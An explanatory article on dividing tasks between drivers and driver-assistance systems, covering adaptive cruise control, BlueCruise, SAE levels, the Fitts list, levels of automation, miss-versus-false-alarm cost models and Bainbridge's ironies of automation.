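# Dividing Tasks Between People and Automated Systems: Assisted Driving and the Psychology of Supervision

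## What do driver-assistance systems take over, and what do they leave to the driver?

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to a person and which to a machine. Where the machine can fail at its tasks, a person usually keeps the job of supervision, which means watching the machine, judging whether it is acting correctly, and intervening when it is not. Pilots and plant operators train for that job, but driver-assistance systems have given it to the general public. Anyone with a driving licence can buy a car that steers itself along a motorway, while the carmaker expects the driver to watch the road throughout.

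### The parts of driving

A machine can take over some parts of driving without the others. Driving involves choosing a route, deciding on manoeuvres such as when to overtake or change lanes, and steering and controlling speed from one second to the next to carry out those choices. It also involves constantly watching for hazards, such as a tyre in the lane or a child at the kerb, and responding to them.

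Carmakers automated speed and steering first. The table shows how the main types of system usually divide the work.

| System | Route choice | Manoeuvre choice | Steering | Speed | Hazard detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Driver | Driver | Driver | System | Driver; the system slows for some vehicles ahead |
| Lane centring | Driver | Driver | System | Driver | Driver |
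| Hands-free partial automation | Driver | Driver; some systems change lanes | System | System | Driver; the system slows for some vehicles ahead |
| Conditional automation, within its set conditions | Driver | System, sometimes within a single lane | System | System | System; the driver must respond to a takeover request |

The last column matters most for supervision. A partially automated car responds to many hazards, and on most trips it may respond to all of them. The driver has to handle the ones it misses, without knowing in advance which ones those will be.

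### How adaptive cruise control keeps its distance

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. A radar, often together with a camera, measures the distance to that vehicle and how fast the distance is shrinking. The controller compares the measured gap with a desired one. A simple version of the rule is:

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

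The standstill distance is the space between the two vehicles once both have stopped. The time gap is how many seconds the car should stay behind the one in front. With a standstill distance of 2 m, a time gap of 1.5 s and a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph), the desired gap is 2 + 1.5 × 30 = 47 m. At half that speed, it falls to 24.5 m. When the actual gap is too short, the controller reduces the throttle or applies the brakes. When the gap is too long, the car speeds up, but only to the driver's set speed.

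This rule is for following, and it assumes that the vehicle in front also needs some distance to stop. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers about 56 m before it stops under hard braking of 8 m/s², and 150 m under moderate braking of 3 m/s². If a vehicle is standing still in the lane, 47 m away is therefore too late to start braking. To stop without emergency braking, the ACC must detect that vehicle from well over 100 m away.

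From a distance, a moving car's radar has difficulty telling a stopped vehicle from signs and bridges, because they all approach at the same speed. If adaptive cruise control (ACC) braked for every such echo, it would slow the car sharply on an empty road. Ford designed the ACC on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors detect them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described this design in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two crashes into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. "Stationary" means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, so the exclusion should not apply to a car that brakes to a halt while the ACC is tracking it. Ford told the investigators that it was concerned about false alarms from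 signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about how sudden, needless braking would affect the traffic behind.

That trade-off is defensible because needless braking on a motorway can also cause crashes. Ford said that it handled false detections in line with the rest of the industry, which suggests that other makers' systems have similar gaps, although the 65 mph figure is Ford's alone. But the trade-off leaves the driver with a specific job, which Ford did little to explain. The company warned in the owner's manual that ACC is not a crash avoidance system, but NTSB found no mention there of the 65 mph cut-off.

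Automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate function that brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted enough, may not respond to a stationary vehicle. On the Mach-E, it nominally works for stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data give high confidence that the object is a real hazard. Ford's representatives said they would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle when speed is high, the road is dark and nearby vehicles are manoeuvring. Human drivers also see hazards late in these conditions.

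### Lane centring, and BlueCruise with and without hands

Lane centring steers the car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane. A camera finds the painted lines, and the controller steers between them. Combining lane centring with ACC gives partial automation, in which the car controls both steering and speed but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

BlueCruise, Ford's version, comes in two modes, and the differences between them are narrower than the names suggest. In either mode the driver has to be looking ahead, with lane markings visible on both sides and the car centred between them, before the system will engage. Both modes also require some force on the steering wheel at the start. According to NTSB, the version on the 2022 Mach-E then differed as follows:

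- In the hands-required mode the driver could use BlueCruise on any type of road, at cruise speeds up to 113 mph. The car checked both the driver's gaze and the force on the wheel, and displayed a first warning after 15 seconds without any steering input.
- In the hands-free mode BlueCruise worked only in "Blue Zones", which are stretches of mapped highway with entrance and exit ramps, and at cruise speeds up to 80 mph. The car checked only the driver's gaze. A driver who accelerated past 80 mph dropped back into the hands-required mode.

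Ford thus confined hands-free driving to simpler roads and lower speeds without reducing what the driver has to watch for. Both modes use the same ACC, which does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, yet hands-free driving is allowed up to 80 mph. A driver could also switch AEB off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise.

### Who must notice that something is wrong?

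SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, a scheme the US road safety regulator has adopted. The full definitions are long, but one question separates the levels well enough for a discussion of supervision.

| SAE level | What the system does | Who must notice that something is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warnings and brief emergency intervention at most | Driver |
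| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steering and speed together | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | All of the driving, under set conditions | System; the driver must notice its request to take over |
| 4, high automation | All of the driving under set conditions, including reaching a safe stop unaided | System |
| 5, full automation | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | System |

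The division of tasks between driver and system changes once, between Levels 2 and 3. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), Liu Fawang of the Equipment Industry Development Center, part of China's industry ministry, called Level 3 the pivotal threshold because the driver no longer has to monitor the road continuously and responsibility can extend to the carmaker and its suppliers.

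Whether a system is Level 2 or Level 3 depends on whether the driver must supervise it, not on how much driving it can do. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro can drive through a city from a starting point to a destination, following the route and choosing manoeuvres as well as steering. DeMattia reported in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes still classes it as Level 2, and the driver must pay attention with hands on the wheel. BMW's Level 2 motorway assistant works hands-free at up to 130 km/h. Its Level 3 system could only follow slow traffic at up to 60 km/h on approved stretches of German motorway, but within those limits nobody had to watch it.

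A driver using only adaptive cruise control still has to steer, and so has a reason to look at the road. When a more capable Level 2 system also handles steering, lane changes and junctions, the driver has almost nothing to do except notice its rare errors.

### Detecting, deciding and acting

A driver supervising an assistance system has to detect that something is wrong, decide whether to intervene, and then act. Each step can fail on its own. Suppose a car moving at 30 m/s is 150 m, or five seconds, from a stopped van. A driver who is looking at a phone does not detect the van. A driver who sees it must still judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, which drivers of ordinary cars never have to do, and the car travels 30 m for each second the driver waits to find out. The driver must then move a foot to the brake or hands to the wheel, and brake or steer correctly.

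Drivers also have to decide when the system is working well enough to be left alone. General Motors (GM) studies this in a simulator near Detroit, where researchers get drivers absorbed in the phone game Candy Crush and then pull them away from it. The researchers look at, among other things, how many seconds a driver needs to take full control. Maureen August, a senior manager at GM Research & Development, said in AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* that the company wants drivers to take over when needed, but not when the vehicle is capable.

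The everyday labels for these systems describe the driver's body, and they line up with the three duties only in part:

- A hands-on system leaves the driver all three duties, with the hands already in place to act.
- A hands-free system leaves all three as well. The driver's hands simply start further from the wheel.
- An eyes-off system takes over the detection of hazards, and its takeover request settles most of the question of whether to intervene. The driver still has to act on the request, which means staying in a fit state to do so.

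Drivers of the Level 3 cars now in trials in China may look away from the road briefly, but they may not close their eyes for long, unfasten the seat belt or leave the seat, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*.

Carmakers can check only some of what is left to the driver. A camera shows roughly where the driver's eyes are pointing, and a sensor in the steering column shows whether the driver's hands are applying force. Neither measures whether the driver understands the scene or can predict what the car will do next.

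### What is on sale at the end of 2026

Private buyers have a wide choice of Level 2 systems. Ford's current version is BlueCruise 1.4, and the company added more than half a million equipped vehicles in 2025, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Ford says that 1.4 stays engaged eight times longer than the first version, which NTSB described. GM has sold its hands-free system, Super Cruise, since 2017. About 750,000 vehicles in North America have it, and GM planned to launch it in Europe in mid-December 2026, according to InsideEVs's *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe*. Mercedes planned to preview a hands-free highway system with some Californian customers in December and release it more widely in the US in spring 2027.

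Tesla's product has the most confusing name. The company sells it in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but it is a Level 2 system. Version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026, and the driver must still watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). In Europe, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December that 1.7 million customers had paid for the system, Teslarati reported in *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). In April he had said that customers would "probably" get an unsupervised version in the last quarter of 2026. By October, Tesla was talking about the second quarter of 2027 for the first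 customer cars to join its robotaxi fleet.

Three carmakers have pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes launched Drive Pilot in the United States in 2023, for use on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Owners paid for the hardware, plus $2,500 a year. Mercedes left the system off the revised S-Class, as Jacobs described in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 until mid-2026, when it withdrew the system for lack of demand, according to the Czech motoring site Auto.cz in *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, shelved a Level 3 system before it reached the market, the Chinese outlet 快科技 reported in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

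The companies gave mostly commercial reasons, but part of the cost comes directly from removing the human supervisor. If nobody is watching, the car needs its own backup in case a component fails. Auto.cz noted that Drive Pilot carried duplicates of the steering, brakes, power supply and some sensors. In a Level 2 car, the driver provides much of that backup, so the carmaker does not have to pay for it.

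AP wrote in October 2026 that no passenger vehicle with eyes-off technology was in production. But China's industry ministry had approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan for designated roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for designated roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. A Changan manager said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* in February 2026 that ordinary consumers could not buy them. In October the ministry was still working on a second batch of trial approvals, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报 in *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026). At the end of 2026, then, a private buyer apparently could not order a new Level 3 car anywhere, although cars that Mercedes and BMW sold earlier remain on the road.

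Several companies aim to launch eyes-off systems in 2028. GM plans to introduce an eyes-off version of Super Cruise that year on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric SUV. Tyson Becker, who runs GM's autonomous vehicle strategy, said that drivers would be able to use a laptop or watch a film while the system is active. GM plans to extend it to petrol-engined full-size SUVs and light pickups, then to crossovers, but gave no date for the wider rollout, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told AP that carmakers are seeking approval state by state, and that it "remains to be seen" where GM will be able to offer the system.

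## How can designers decide which tasks to give to a machine?

*Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review from Idaho National Laboratory, starts by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either question is no, designers have to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Complete automation is still not achievable for private cars.

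*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes the traditional methods using a classification from the engineer William Rouse. Under comparison allocation, designers give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Under leftover allocation, they automate everything they can and leave the rest to people. Under economic allocation, they automate a task only if that costs less than hiring someone to do it. Carmakers do something like economic allocation when they rely on the driver of a Level 2 car instead of installing duplicate brakes and steering, although they don't pay the driver.

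### The Fitts list

Comparison allocation dates from 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. He and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day in a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce in full:

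| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
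| Reasoning inductively | Handling highly complex operations, that is, doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who applied this list to driving would automate speed and steering, which require quick, precise and repetitive control, and leave the driver to spot and judge hazards. Carmakers have done roughly that. But the driver of a partially automated car now watches a system that deals with nearly all hazards, instead of spotting them while steering around them. Watching something work correctly for hours is itself a repetitive, routine task, the kind Fitts gave to machines.

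Jordan, an early critic, accepted in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. He argued that once engineers can describe a person's work in the same terms as a machine's, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so designers who keep making the comparison will end up removing the person from the system. Jordan wanted them to treat people and machines as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

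Fitts had already seen this problem. He wrote in 1962 that anyone who understood how a person performs a function would have a model for building a machine to do it. He concluded that if people could not build the machine, this only showed what psychologists did not yet know. He also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Many of the entries no longer hold. In *Automation as alien* (2014), the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan called the list "well out of date" because sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities that Fitts credited to people. De Winter and Dodou had already conceded much of this in 2011, citing chess, face recognition and lip-reading. But Fitts compared people only with "present-day machines", and he warned in his report that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

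A more basic problem is that the list treats each task separately. It ignores how the tasks fit together and how a person's fatigue, motivation and skill change once the other tasks are gone. Dekker and Woods, two researchers who study people in complex systems, argued in 2002 that designers who think they are replacing a human weakness with a machine are creating new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They wanted designers to stop asking who does what and instead make automation work well with people as part of a team.

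The list also has no numbers. A designer may want to know how much better a driver is than a camera at recognising a dark van on an unlit road, and at what speed the answer changes. Sheridan pointed out that such data depend on the context and are mostly unavailable.

De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation. They defend the list as a scientific theory that explains the allocations engineers have already made, and they judge it by six criteria from the cognitive sciences: plausible assumptions, consistency with what is known, ease of understanding, simplicity, fit to existing data, and ability to extend to new cases. In their view it does well on all six, because engineers mostly automate a task when a machine performs it better. They add that later models with more variables tend to cover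 narrower situations, and that the complementary approaches do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function.

This is a fair reply to critics who wanted the list to include everything. It helps a designer less, because a theory of what engineers usually do is not advice on what they should do next. The good fit with practice could also have arisen because engineers automated whatever was easiest. They would then have automated routine control first and left judgement to people, with much the same result as following Fitts.

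De Winter and Dodou suspect that few people have read the 1951 report beyond its table. In it, Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. They wrote that an air traffic controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual flying. They wanted people to have active tasks. Designers who used only the table left out this advice on supervision.

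### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function to either a person or a machine, but most real systems fall somewhere between the two. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a decision the computer takes over. The table shows a simplified version reproduced by Inagaki, using an imaginary car that helps with lane changes as an example. These levels are separate from the SAE's six.

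| Level | The computer's part | Lane-change example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The driver checks, decides and steers |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A display shows every possible move |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the two best |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests moving left |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It moves left once the driver presses a button |
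| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It moves left in five seconds unless the driver cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the person | It moves left and says so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The driver has to look up why it moved |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It reports some moves and not others |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It moves left whatever the driver does |

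The default changes between levels 5 and 6. If the driver does nothing, for example because they are looking at a phone, the car carries out the manoeuvre at level 6 but not at level 5. Inagaki also places the limit of human final authority between these two levels.

But a single number does not describe most systems well. The collision avoidance system in airliners tracks other aircraft, works out whether one is on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend, but the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre. Its detection of danger is highly automated, and Inagaki puts it at level 4 for choosing and carrying out the response.

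Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer chooses a level of automation for each stage. At the first stage, a system might display what its sensors detect or filter that information first. Inagaki gives the example of an airliner's fire bell, which can stay silent during takeoff until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, because an alarm before then could do more harm than good.

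After choosing provisional levels, the designer estimates what they would do to the person in the system. Parasuraman and colleagues give priority to four effects:

- mental workload;
- situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next;
- complacency, a form of overreliance, which means depending on automation more than its real reliability warrants;
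- loss of manual skill.

The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action could do, and how easily the parts of the system fit together. Any of these may be a reason to go back and choose a different level of automation.

In the late 1990s, a committee of the US National Research Council applied this reasoning to air traffic control. According to Inagaki, it wanted high automation for acquiring and analysing information. Computers already did much of this work. The committee wanted human controllers to keep making the decisions, apart from some computer aids then under development. In the corresponding diagram of the 2000 model, high automation is allowed for low-risk decisions, but a low level is recommended for high-risk ones.

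### ACC with lane centring, stage by stage

The four stages show where ACC with lane centring is strong and what it leaves to the driver.

| Stage | What the car does | What the driver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Measures the gap ahead, the closing speed and the position of the lane lines | Look for everything else |
| Analysing it | Picks out a vehicle to follow and discards echoes that it treats as clutter | Recognise a hazard that the car has missed or discarded |
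| Deciding | Chooses acceleration and steering without asking | Choose the set speed and the lane, and judge whether to intervene |
| Acting | Works the throttle, brakes and steering | Override with the pedals or the wheel |

On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the car's moment-to-moment decisions are at about level 7 or above. It brakes for a slower vehicle without asking for approval, although the driver can override it. Designers following the 2000 model would normally choose a lower level for decisions that can kill people. But a car at 30 m/s that needed approval for every small steering correction would be useless, so the designer can hardly lower the level without giving the steering back to the driver. The designer can still make the automation more reliable, restrict where it operates, or help the driver see what it is doing.

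The reliability of a single system also varies with the situation. ACC may follow a moving car for hours without an error and still fail to respond to a stationary one at high speed, as Ford's did. An average reliability figure would hide this difference, so a designer applying the model has to assess the two situations separately. The effects on the driver are also mixed, because the system removes much of the physical work and, with it, much of the driver's reason to keep track of the road.

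Inagaki examined another weak point, a vehicle cutting in. If car C moves into the gap while ACC is following car A, the driver may believe that the system has switched to following C and wait for it to brake. If the system is still measuring the distance to A, neither it nor the driver slows down for C. Inagaki listed the possible combinations of the car the system is following and the car the driver thinks it is following. In several of them the two differ, including those where the system has lost its target on a bend. He recommended an interface that shows the driver which vehicle the system has recognised. Even a perfect display would not prevent every crash, since car C may cut in too closely for the driver or the system to stop in time.

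### Do levels of automation predict anything?

Designers want to know in advance how changing the level of automation will affect people's performance. David Kaber, a human factors researcher, has defended the levels as a guide to this, though he accepts that experiments have given inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results are too poor to justify his defence. By their account, Kaber wants finer-grained levels and better data, and sees no reason to abandon a handy framework until there is a replacement.

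Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied process control in realistic simulators, argued that most of the supporting evidence comes from students doing simplified laboratory tasks. They found that only four of the 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis had participants who were not students, and they added an experiment of their own. The table gives rank correlations between the degree of automation and two outcomes. A value of 1 means the outcome rose consistently with automation, a negative value means it tended to fall, and 0 means there was no statistically reliable trend.

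| Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel, outside their own expertise | −0.82 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic scenarios | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Commercial airline pilots | 1 | No figure |
| Licensed nuclear plant operators (their own experiment) | 0 | 1 |

No designer could make a confident prediction from these figures, but they are weaker evidence that levels have no effect. The method counts two conditions as tied unless their difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment can produce a zero even if there is a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method.

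They also cite designers and operators who tried using levels of automation and gave them up. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels but found that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer in ways that do not form a hierarchy. According to a 2013 report on flight path management, those airlines let pilots choose a suitable combination instead. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

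Kaber pointed to the SAE's driving levels as evidence that levels of automation are a useful idea. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the SAE levels are a simplification negotiated by stakeholders and that they leave out functions such as automatic emergency braking. Both sides may be right, because the SAE levels define who is responsible for noticing a problem, and they can do that well without predicting whether the person will notice it. "Level 2" therefore doesn't indicate how well drivers supervise the system.

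It is also unclear how far the doubts about nuclear plants apply to cars. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may support useful predictions for simple work that students can learn in a few hours. Drivers usually get less training than that in using lane centring, so they resemble the students more than the licensed operators, but driving on public roads is more complex than a simple laboratory task.

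### Weighing misses against false alarms

For detecting failures or hazards, designers can make the comparison with numbers, if they have them. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed calculating the expected value of giving the task to a person and to a machine, and choosing the better of the two. If correct decisions carry no cost or benefit of their own, this comes down to the expected cost of mistakes:

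expected cost = p × miss rate × miss cost + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × false-alarm cost

Here p is the probability that a hazard is present on a given occasion. The miss rate is the share of hazards that the detector fails to report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without a hazard on which it reports one.

Take some invented figures. A miss costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 1. The human misses 20% of hazards and gives false alarms on 1% of harmless occasions. The machine misses only 5%, but gives false alarms on 20%. The expected costs per occasion are:

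| | p = 0.001 | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.200 + 0.010 = 0.210 | 0.400 + 0.010 = 0.410 |
| Machine | 0.050 + 0.200 = 0.250 | 0.100 + 0.200 = 0.300 |

In each sum, the first term comes from misses and the second from false alarms. The human has the lower total when there is one hazard in 1,000 occasions, and the machine has the lower total when there are two. The totals are equal when p is about 0.00127, or one hazard in roughly 790 occasions. The detectors' error rates are the same in every case, so a designer who knew only those rates could not say which detector was better.

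This helps to explain Ford's decision to make ACC ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. If p falls to 0.0002, the machine's expected loss in this example is 0.210 per occasion, almost all of it from false alarms, while the human's is 0.050. Leaving the task to the driver then looks sensible. But the calculation assumes that the driver still misses only 20% of hazards after handing over the speed and steering. If the driver misses far more, the calculation underestimates the human's expected loss.

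The example also assumes a choice between the human and the machine, but a Level 2 car has both. If they watched independently and either could raise the alarm, both would miss a hazard only 1% of the time (0.20 × 0.05), and false alarms would rise to 20.8%. At p = 0.002, the cost would be about 0.228, compared with 0.300 for the machine alone. This benefit is lost if the human stops watching because the machine is there, and the cost returns to 0.300.

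False alarms can also make the person and the machine work less well together. At p = 0.002, only about one in 106 of the machine's alarms is genuine. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes how people who receive many false alarms may start ignoring the machine, which is called the "cry-wolf" effect. It cites work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an automatic aid could outperform the person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate was fairly low. A designer who gave every false alarm a fixed penalty of 1 would miss this effect, because each false alarm may also make the person slower to believe the next alarm.

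### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The Fitts list and the expected-cost rule both treat a person's abilities as fixed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation changes those abilities. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators monitor chemical production or power generation, with some examples from aircraft.

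In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge described designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove the operator from the system. She considered designers' own errors a major source of operating problems, though few people had published data on them. The designer also leaves the operator every task that nobody has worked out how to automate, which can produce an arbitrary collection of duties with little thought for how to support the person doing them.

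On top of those leftovers, the operator gets two new jobs: to monitor the automatic system, and to take over when it fails.

Operators need physical skill to take over from a machine. Bainbridge described studies in which plant operators had to move a process to a new output level. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its target with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth. This skill fades without use. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

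Operators also need knowledge of the process. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching cannot fully replace this experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

The operator must also know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time to do this, and must act on minimal information until there is time to check and think.

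Monitoring may be harder than it seems. Bainbridge claimed, citing laboratory work on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. If she is right, an automatic alarm has to monitor the display, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

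Her most serious objection to monitoring, which led her to conclude that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," applies even if the operator never gets bored. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer may decide faster than a person can, using more information and more exact criteria, and nobody can check such decisions one by one as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and human judgement is a doubtful check if it was not good enough to make the decisions in the first place.

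Automation can also hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a developing fault holds the readings steady until it no longer can, and the operator then takes over a system that is already out of control. Some versions of the Fitts list counted graceful degradation, a gradual decline in performance, among people's advantages over machines. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than copy this trait.

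The operators' attitudes also matter in her account. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought monitoring without the skill to take over was one of the worst kinds of job. It was very boring but carried a lot of responsibility, and it gave operators no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility required.

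Bainbridge did not conclude that engineers should automate less. Her remedies depended on how fast a process can fail and how safely it can stop:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down.
- If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process.
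- If there is a little more time, operators can gain some of it with responses that they have practised many times on a realistic simulator.
- Operators should keep up their skills through a short period of manual control in each shift, or through simulator practice where that is impractical.
- Rare events that someone must notice quickly need alarms, and if necessary alarms on the alarms.

Emergency training is limited because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

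Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies, and some parts of it fit cars better than others. Most drivers still drive manually some of the time, so they may lose physical skill more slowly than operators of a plant that runs itself for months. Knowing the current situation is harder in a car, because a driver may have five seconds to understand it where a plant operator could have minutes. A car on a motorway cannot simply switch itself off, and its owner may never have practised handling a failure in a simulator.

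Later research on other jobs repeats her main conclusion. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* notes that as automated systems develop, fewer operators become responsible for more of the difficult final decisions.

### Allocation that changes during operation

If a person loses skill and awareness by handing over a task permanently, a designer might arrange for the person to take it back from time to time. Inagaki gave the example of controlling an airliner's sideways course and its height. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff. They may let the automation control height during the climb and both functions during the cruise, then take one back for the descent. A fixed assignment of the two functions would not be practical for a whole flight.

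Inagaki distinguishes sharing control, where a person and a computer work on a function at the same time, from trading control, where responsibility passes from one to the other. A lane-keeping system that adds some force to the driver's steering is an example of shared control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate which arrangement better avoids the pitfalls of automation in cars in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

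A change of allocation is adaptive, in Inagaki's terms, when the system has criteria for when to make it. He describes three kinds:

- A critical event can trigger the change. This is fairly simple to build, but it takes little account of how busy the particular operator is.
- Measurements of the person, such as heart rate, pupil size or performance, can trigger it. They fit the individual, but the sensors may react to small fluctuations, and a drop in performance may show up only after the person needed help.
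- A model can predict when the person will be overloaded. That could give an earlier warning, if anyone can build a good enough model.

Frequent switching causes its own problems. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and the shortest cycles disrupted performance. An operator may also not notice the change or understand why it happened.

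Sheridan separates adaptive automation, which switches control between person and machine by itself, from adaptable automation, which switches when the person tells it to. He wrote in 2014 that almost all automation in aviation was adaptable. One reason for keeping the person in charge is that the computer can be wrong, and if it could switch control itself, the operator would have to watch for bad switches as well. The aviation design principle of human-centred automation also requires that a person always have final authority.

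Rouse objected that people have the least attention to spare when they most need help. Somebody with enough time to instruct an automatic assistant could probably do the task without one. The experiments that Inagaki reviewed are inconclusive. In one, people managed a set of tasks more efficiently if they chose when to switch on the automation. In another, having the computer make the switch seemed better when workload changed abruptly. In a third, tired participants were less likely to use automation that would have helped them.

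Two crashes show the dangers of giving a machine too little control and too much. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a terrain warning by applying full thrust, but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. Inagaki argued that the aircraft could have avoided the crash by retracting them automatically, since a pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot counteracted his pressure on the controls as if it were a disturbance, and the aircraft received opposing commands until it crashed.

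Inagaki thought that general principles could not answer the question, and built a mathematical model of a specific case, an engine failure alert during takeoff. The pilot should stop if the plane is below a certain speed, called V1, but above that speed should continue and make an emergency landing later. The pilot may have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, decide whether it is genuine and begin to act. Inagaki calculated the expected loss from wrong or late decisions, allowing for false alerts and for a pilot who hesitates.

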